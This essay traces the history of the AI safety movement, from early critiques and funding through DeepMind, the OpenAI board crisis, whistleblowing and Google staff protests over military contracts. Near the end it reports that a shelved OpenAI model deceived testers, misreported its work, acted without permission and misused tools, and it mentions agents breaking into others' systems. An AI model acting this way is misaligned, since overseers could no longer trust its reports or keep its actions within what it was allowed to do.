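Karnofsky's other main objection has lasted better. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if the institute designed a "Friendly" machine and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the proof. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test them and learn from the results. This is an objection to the institute's remedy, and if anything it makes the danger look harder to avoid.

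### What AI researchers thought

Most academic computer scientists in these years either ignored the argument or treated it as science fiction. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel to consider it. In its published terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long-term future. After months of discussing it by email and phone, many of the panel's members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

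*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but the interim report did not include that explanation. The closest it came was a remark that AI researchers themselves found progress rather disappointing. Slow progress was a fair reason not to hurry in 2009, but it has no bearing on what would happen once progress sped up.

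Despite its scepticism, the panel agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. They took nearer problems more seriously, including privacy, legal liability and malicious software that could learn about its victims. They recommended preparing for such malware even though, as far as they knew, none had yet appeared, but they did not apply the same reasoning to loss of control.

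AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, none of them from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. The movement got more recognition from the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who was then a research director at Google. The third edition, published in December 2009, mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI. It also raised an objection from the theory of computation, that some problems may be too hard for any algorithm to solve efficiently, which could prevent an intelligence explosion. The resulting limit on machines might still be well above human ability.

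By Gamson's first test, the movement had begun to gain acceptance, since a textbook mentioned it, but it had no seat on the panel. The second test hardly applied yet, because the institute hoped to solve the problem itself and had asked companies for very little.

Its isolation was partly a choice. Yudkowsky and his readers discussed their ideas on their own blogs and published much of their research themselves, with little of the review that a university department or journal would have required. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks this way but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. The freedom let them work on a question few departments would have funded, but it also left some basic objections unanswered for years. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read Karnofsky's criticisms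 before publication and largely agreed that they were either correct or not clearly answered in the institute's writings.

### Effective altruist money

In 2012 Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute to donors and thought it would do more for its own mission with less money. But he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He later led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which made AI safety a focus in 2016 and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

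MIRI, the institute Karnofsky had criticised, was one of the beneficiaries. It received $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the total was over $14.7 million by July 2022, which is far more than Thiel's matching offer. Open Philanthropy's account of a grant to MIRI named Karnofsky as one of the three people behind its judgements.

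Thiel seems to have stopped giving to the field after 2015. Effective altruists replaced him as its main supporters and funded much more than one institute. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund, which spent heavily on AI safety until his exchange went bankrupt that November.

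Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the community that this money helped to create in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Their subject was how people who share moral convictions also come to share ways of producing knowledge. They traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and then analysed four sites where the community forms and maintains itself, which Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, also lists:

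- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

The paper by Ahmed and her colleagues opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, takes career advice from the community, joins a technology company to build language models and reads the forums in the evening. They found that the community's members had spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas would keep influencing the debate even when it lost a donor such as Bankman-Fried.

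The study is good evidence about how the movement recruits and keeps its members, but it is descriptive, doesn't count how many people took each route, and mostly covers the years after 2014. It also doesn't show whether the community's beliefs are true. Most academic fields train their own recruits and decide among themselves what counts as good work. This movement differs in that one small group of donors paid for so much of it.

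### Is safety part of the same ideology as the race?

Gebru and Torres (2024) give a much harsher account in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Timnit Gebru, whose departure from Google was discussed earlier, now runs her own research institute, and Émile Torres is a philosopher. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). They argue that these beliefs motivate much of the race to build general AI and go back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. In their view, the eugenicists' prejudices survive among the people building general AI, where they harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which safety protocols are possible.

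The history of the Singularity Institute supports the claim that the AI safety movement and the AI companies have a common origin. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the same transhumanist mailing list, the institute began as a project to build superintelligent AI, and its two best-known early donors put money into a company with that aim. So many of the movement's founders and funders were also involved in efforts to build AI that it is hard to regard the movement as an outside check on the companies.

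In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, and questions whether the label tells us anything. The 1998 emails give some support to this doubt. Two transhumanists took opposite sides on whether a superintelligence would be moral, and one of them later changed sides while remaining a transhumanist. The label would not have predicted either man's view on the question that mattered most. The calculation about the paperclip machine's off switch also gives the same result whoever does it, and Wiener reached a similar conclusion with no connection to any of these groups.

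Gebru and Torres are more convincing when they write about accountability, because even a sound argument can be useful to a company that wants to be trusted with a dangerous technology.

By 2014 the movement had institutes on both sides of the Atlantic, and only one of the four below was in or near Silicon Valley. Its main donors had all become rich in computing or the internet, though Martin and Tallinn had done so largely outside California.

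| Organisation | Founders | Place | Main early donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, later MIRI (2000) | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins | Atlanta area, then the Bay Area from 2005 | The Atkinses, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn |
| Future of Humanity Institute (2005) | Nick Bostrom | Oxford | James Martin |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012) | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Cambridge, England | Jaan Tallinn |
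| Future of Life Institute (2014) | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Boston area | Jaan Tallinn, then Elon Musk from 2015 |

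## DeepMind and OpenAI, founded by people who feared AI

Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, and Yudkowsky wanted to solve the safety problem before anyone built a superintelligent machine. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI accepted much of the same warning but concluded that worried people should build the technology themselves and restrain their own companies with contracts, charters and boards. As founders, they had about as much influence inside the industry as critics can have, so if insiders can ever get the safeguards they ask for, it should be at these companies.

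### DeepMind's bargain with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Legg had called Yudkowsky's minefield rule risky two years earlier, but agreed with him about the stakes. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said nobody had a good estimate. Hassabis was more hopeful and spoke of AI mainly as a tool for science, but he told interviewers that a lab nearing AGI should pause and let scientists examine the system closely before making it stronger.

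They found their first big investor through Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at its 2010 Singularity Summit, where they hoped to meet Peter Thiel, its best-known donor. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million that DeepMind raised, according to *DeepMind and Google* (*1843* magazine, 2019). He was an odd patron for a cautious company, since he had told the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, also invested. Both later said they had wanted some influence over DeepMind, or at least to watch it closely. The early investors earned a 5,000 percent return when the company was sold, which would be about £70 million on Thiel's stake.

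Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind needed Google's computers and cash, but its founders bargained hard over control. According to 9to5Google, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement barred Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. On paper, this was a major concession, because DeepMind existed to build AGI.

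The ethics board's influence depended on who sat on it, and Google did not tell the public. Three years after the sale, the *Guardian* was still asking about the board in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Google's safety council, which included Musk, met just once, at SpaceX in 2015, and Musk came away thinking it was worthless. In October 2017 DeepMind launched an "ethics and society" unit, which *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) presents as an effort to calm fears that AI would slip out of human control. The unit did useful work studying how new technologies affect society, but it gave nobody outside Google a veto.

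Meanwhile DeepMind's managers were negotiating for legal independence. The options included a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure non-profits use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives. Alphabet's refusal was understandable, because DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and few owners would keep paying such bills for a company they no longer controlled.

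In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not have the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis wrote in a public post that AGI now felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture (quoted in ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*). He may have more influence that way. But he and his co-founders had designed the 2014 agreement for the moment when AGI came within reach, and it is unclear whether any of it survives.

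By Gamson's tests, DeepMind is a case of co-optation. Google accepted the founders from the start and in 2023 put Hassabis in charge of nearly all its AI research. But the founders had asked for AGI to be controlled by people other than Google's managers, and they didn't get that. Google may have meant its promise in 2014. AGI looked remote then, so Google had almost nothing to lose by promising to give up control of it, but it had more to lose as the technology improved.

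### "Someone other than Google"

The sale of DeepMind alarmed Musk, who had tried to put together a rival bid to keep it away from Google. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk to say he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the programme that built the atomic bomb, and said the project's technology would belong to the world.

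The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which became public because Musk later sued. These emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than their later statements, because the founders wrote them privately and years before the dispute. Still, lawyers on both sides chose which ones to use.

By June the plan was firmer. Altman told Musk that the lab should aim to be the first to build general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", according to the index of trial documents kept by Tech Emails. They had also discussed a public letter calling for regulation. In an exchange reproduced in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman suggested waiting until the lab was running to release the letter, along with his thoughts on what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support the letter once it was out. Musk agreed.

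George Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit would explain why OpenAI's founders planned to ask for rules only after they had a company for the rules to protect. Altman did ask the US Senate for licensing in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead of its competitors. The emails are also consistent with a more innocent explanation, that the founders waited because politicians listen to people who run laboratories.

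OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever among its founders. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion because he thought a smaller figure would sound "hopeless" beside the spending of Google and Facebook. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024). Even before the launch, Musk wrote in an email, which OpenAI later published, that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better.

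Fear of DeepMind persisted. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. When the founders discussed a profit-making company in 2017, Musk wanted control of it. Brockman and Sutskever replied that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure that could let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk left the board in February 2018. Brockman and Sutskever's reasoning was sound, but it also applies to anyone else who might run such a lab, including Altman.

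Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk announced an appeal, The Free Press Journal reported.

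### A promise to help a rival, and a limit on profit

OpenAI set out those promises most fully in the charter it published in April 2018. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said its primary duty was to humanity. Its most unusual promise was that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

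This promise was a serious attempt to prevent a race in which each lab cuts its safety work for fear that another will finish first. If every lab made the same promise and trusted the others to keep it, the leader could slow down without losing its lead.

But OpenAI kept the power to decide whether a rival was close enough and whether its values were good enough, and no outsider could enforce the clause. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, and a company that believes this always has a reason to conclude that no rival qualifies.

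OpenAI has never invoked the clause. Its new statement of principles, published in April 2026, contains no promise to step aside for a careful rival, according to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further. This expectation covers more than one company's conduct, but it is much less definite than the old promise. Under a 2025 rule, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a line that critics attacked in Fortune (2025). OpenAI attached conditions, including a public announcement and a check that the change would not add much risk. Even so, a careless rival may give OpenAI a reason to relax its requirements.

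The other founding safeguard limited profit. By 2018 the founders agreed that building AGI would cost billions of dollars, more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion in total by 2023.

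OpenAI said the cap would keep investors from wanting to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophic. But a limit of 100 times their investment still leaves investors plenty of incentive to hurry. It affects their behaviour only when returns are close to that limit and another billion in revenue would bring them nothing.

A third limit, originally meant to keep AGI out of commercial hands, was a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces how the clause changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract, so the two companies reportedly agreed that AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. In October 2025 they agreed to let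 an independent panel of experts decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

### Five days in November 2023

All these promises depended on the non-profit's board, which could overrule the investors. By November 2023 it had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and board chairman, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The three who did not work for OpenAI were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose founding Open Philanthropy had funded. Holden Karnofsky had also joined the board after Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and he served until 2021. The movement that had funded the warnings therefore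 shared legal control of a leading lab.

| | Legal power | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Could dismiss the chief executive and choose its own members | Could not make anyone stay or keep the computers running |
| Microsoft | No vote and no seat | Ran OpenAI's computers, held a licence to its technology and could hire its staff |
| Other investors | No vote | Could abandon a planned purchase of employees' shares |
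| Employees | None over the board | Could leave together |

On Friday, November 17, the three outside directors and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples, and they made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, followed by three senior researchers.

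Investors and OpenAI's executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Murati sided with him, and on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

The angry employees could now credibly threaten to leave. On Monday they circulated a letter demanding that the directors resign and warning that they might go to Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

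The directors could take Altman back or keep control of an almost empty company, whose staff would continue the same work at Microsoft without a non-profit overseeing them. Late on Tuesday they agreed to his return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, alongside Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

The employees had more than one reason to sign. Many admired Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner told them this could be consistent with its mission, according to the *New York Times*. She was right under a charter that put humanity first, but her argument was unlikely to persuade people whose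 savings were in the company.

It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to colleagues and setting them against each other. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Altman then rejoined the board.

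So this was an imperfect test of the safeguard, because the board might have won if it had explained itself, lined up a successor and warned Microsoft. Toner and McCauley drew a broader conclusion in *The Economist* in May 2024, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The table supports them on one point, whatever mistakes the directors made. OpenAI had given its board the right to stop the company, but the company's largest supplier could offer every employee a way to carry on.

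### Computing power, silence and the right to warn

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had made a promise that was easier to check. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to that date to a new "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's computing power was growing fast, so the pledged amount would have become a smaller share of the total over time. If the total quadrupled, the share would fall to 5 percent.

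The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dispersed their group among other teams. Leike wrote that his people had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never come close to getting its 20 percent of computing power and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike moved to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

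Most people who left said much less. The journalist Kelsey Piper explained why in Vox that same month. Departing employees had 60 days to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the shares he could lose made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

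In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI had let employees exit only if they gave up their voice. The public could see that safety researchers were leaving but could not learn what they knew. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares away. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

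On June 4, 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

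- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that allows staff to criticise the company publicly while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The fourth is the hardest to grant, since a company would have to let an employee decide that its own procedures had failed. No frontier lab agreed to the whole list. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that it did so after the press had exposed its exit agreements. The staff got most of what they wanted on contracts by making the matter public.

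### The non-profit keeps control, with outside help

In 2024 OpenAI began planning to free its business from the non-profit's control, because investors wanted ordinary shares in an ordinary company. Musk went to court to stop it. Twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a brief arguing that the non-profit's control was essential to the mission they had joined for. More importantly, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, could block the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

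It completed the change that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. On safety questions, the agreement with the attorneys general requires directors to consider only the mission. The change also removed the cap on profits, when investors already valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, high enough for the cap to matter in practice.

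OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the company's tax filings year by year and found that the 2024 filing cut the mission to a single sentence about making AGI benefit all of humanity, with no mention of safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, drew attention to the loss of the word "safely". The missing word is weak evidence about what OpenAI does. The committee's power to stop a release matters more, but most of the members who would have to use it also sit on the board that oversees the business selling the product.

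### A release that OpenAI gave up

The best evidence that the founders' worries still influence decisions came in September 2026, when OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in internal alignment tests. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

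OpenAI scrapped the release of a model that was better than earlier ones at finishing long tasks without help. It announced the decision a day before its annual conference for software developers, customers it was trying to win from Anthropic. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from being lazy. The new model was less lazy but fell short of the company's standard.

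OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for giving up the model. A programming assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product, and OpenAI had just been through a summer in which its agents broke into other organisations' systems. Another scandal could have harmed it more than a missed launch. Both explanations are plausible, but a company that cared only about the launch could have shipped the model with a warning, as software firms do with known faults. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI also asked for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop", even if this delays more capable models. Giving up the model was an immediate sacrifice, whereas the proposal will have little effect on OpenAI until other countries agree to it.

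### Did the founders start the race they feared?

Critics of both companies object that people who feared AI created the competition that now makes it dangerous. Much of the companies' history supports this objection. DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through a summit about the singularity. Google's purchase of DeepMind led Musk and Altman to start OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI's leaders led some of its staff to start Anthropic. OpenAI then rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Until then the labs had been fairly cautious about releasing language models. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

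Altman's defence, in his first email to Musk, was that AI would come anyway. But even if nobody can stop a technology, people can change how quickly it arrives and how many laboratories compete to build it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google alone would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a more careful lab would have a 10 percent chance. If the careful lab enters and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls to 15 percent. But if competition makes both labs rush, adding more than five points to the risk at each, the careful lab has made the world more dangerous by joining. In his email, Altman considered who should finish first but did not address how a second lab would affect Google's behaviour.

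The objection is weaker as a claim about the whole history. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 to improve machine translation, and chips would have become faster even if Musk had not worried about AI. Facebook and several Chinese companies were also hiring AI researchers. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, the race would probably have begun later, though nobody can say how much later, and with different competitors.

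Safety research also sped up the race. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, Leike and Dario Amodei, published a method for training AI on human judgements. People compare pairs of results, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the AI is trained to score well with that model. The researchers wanted machines to pursue goals that nobody can easily write down, the problem Wiener had described with his bottle factory. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that merely continued text into ChatGPT, which answered questions helpfully. The work advanced alignment, but it also created the market that set off Hassabis's "wartime".

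The founders could reply that a race among people who understand the danger is better than one among people who don't. That depends on whether they act on their understanding when doing so is expensive, and OpenAI's record there is mixed. The founders belonged to the industry from the start, so only Gamson's second test remains, which here is whether OpenAI kept the promises they made in 2018 and 2019. It has dropped the pledge to help a rival and the cap on profits, and it gave its alignment team far less computing power than it had announced. This is co-optation, as at DeepMind, except that the founders themselves did much to weaken OpenAI's commitments.

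Individual groups inside OpenAI fared differently. The four directors who dismissed Altman had to take him back, and three of them lost their seats, which counts as collapse in Gamson's table. The departing staff won back their right to speak, and in September 2026 the safety researchers got a full response when the company gave up a finished model because of their evidence. In both of these successes, OpenAI's managers made the concession and kept the power to decide differently next time. Attempts to move that power elsewhere failed at both companies, with one partial exception. The foundation kept control of OpenAI, but in that case two state attorneys general could refuse the alternative.

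## The ethics critics inside Google, 2018 to 2021

DeepMind's founders and OpenAI's directors had contracts and votes to bargain with, but most people who object to what an AI company does have only their jobs there. Google's employees tested how much influence their jobs gave them, first in a 2018 protest against a military contract and then in a 2020 dispute over a research paper. Both complaints concerned harms that critics saw in technology Google was already selling or using, not machines escaping control.

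### Project Maven

The Pentagon's drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch, so in April 2017 it started Project Maven to develop software that would help find what mattered in the footage. Google joined that September under an 18-month contract, which Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed in March 2018. A Google spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only" (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). But the same software could help the military choose targets for drone strikes.

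Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war", according to CNAS's *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. They asked him to cancel the Pentagon contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The letter had about 3,100 signatures in early April and more than 4,000 by June, or nearly one employee in twenty. About a dozen people resigned.

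On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with "no follow-on", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). A week later Pichai published a set of AI Principles listing uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He said Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

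The employees got somewhat less than they had asked for, since Google finished the contract instead of cancelling it and gave up weapons but not all military work. They still got the substance, so by Gamson's tests this was a full response. It also had a price. Greene had told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, but emails leaked to Gizmodo showed that executives hoped for as much as $250 million a year. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the new principles. (It also lacked some of the necessary security certifications.)

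### Google drops the weapons ban

Google had written the ban and could delete it without asking anyone. It did so on February 4, 2025, in a blog post that Demis Hassabis co-wrote. He cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google now weighs a project's likely benefits against its risks instead of keeping a list of forbidden uses.

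Staff protests were already no longer effective by then. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 percent of the lab, asked its leaders to keep its technology from military users. Months later, one of them said they had received "no meaningful response", according to a report summarised in Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. That year Google also fired dozens of employees who protested against Project Nimbus, its contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government.

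In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse, arguing that Google cannot see what happens on a classified network and so can only be sure of avoiding harmful uses by rejecting the work altogether. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also denies Google any veto over lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters on request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the wording on surveillance and weapons is only a wish and does not bind the Pentagon.

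Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, his account of the campaign, he writes that he thought Google could easily replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never told Turner what they thought of it. Google signed the deal, and Turner resigned in June.

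This is one man's account, and he is angry about the events he describes. He does credit Google with abandoning a bid for a drone contract, which suggests that its internal ethics review still has some force. Dean left in August to co-found a company, but Alphabet is one of its founding investors (Nusca, 2026, *A sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind*). Nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon.

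A letter from Google employees worked in 2018, but one in 2026 failed. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, why the outcomes differed. She said that layoffs had weakened employees across the industry, and that after Maven Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that staff used to organise. The 2026 letter also had far less support; fewer than 1% of Google employees signed it.

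Refusing had also become riskier. OpenAI and Musk's xAI had accepted similar terms, while Anthropic had refused them and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", telling military contractors to stop using its products. In 2018 Google risked losing contracts, but in 2026 it could expect the government to punish it. Any of these changes might have defeated the letter, and because they happened together, it is hard to say which mattered most.

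DeepMind's London staff have since tried to unionise, which depends less on management's goodwill. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two trade unions. Their demands included a restored weapons ban, an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Paul's *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (2026). Google declined but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). In November the unions applied for a ballot to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes. The result would legally bind Google, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) explains. At the start of December the staff expected to vote soon, Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind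 Employees Have Leverage*.

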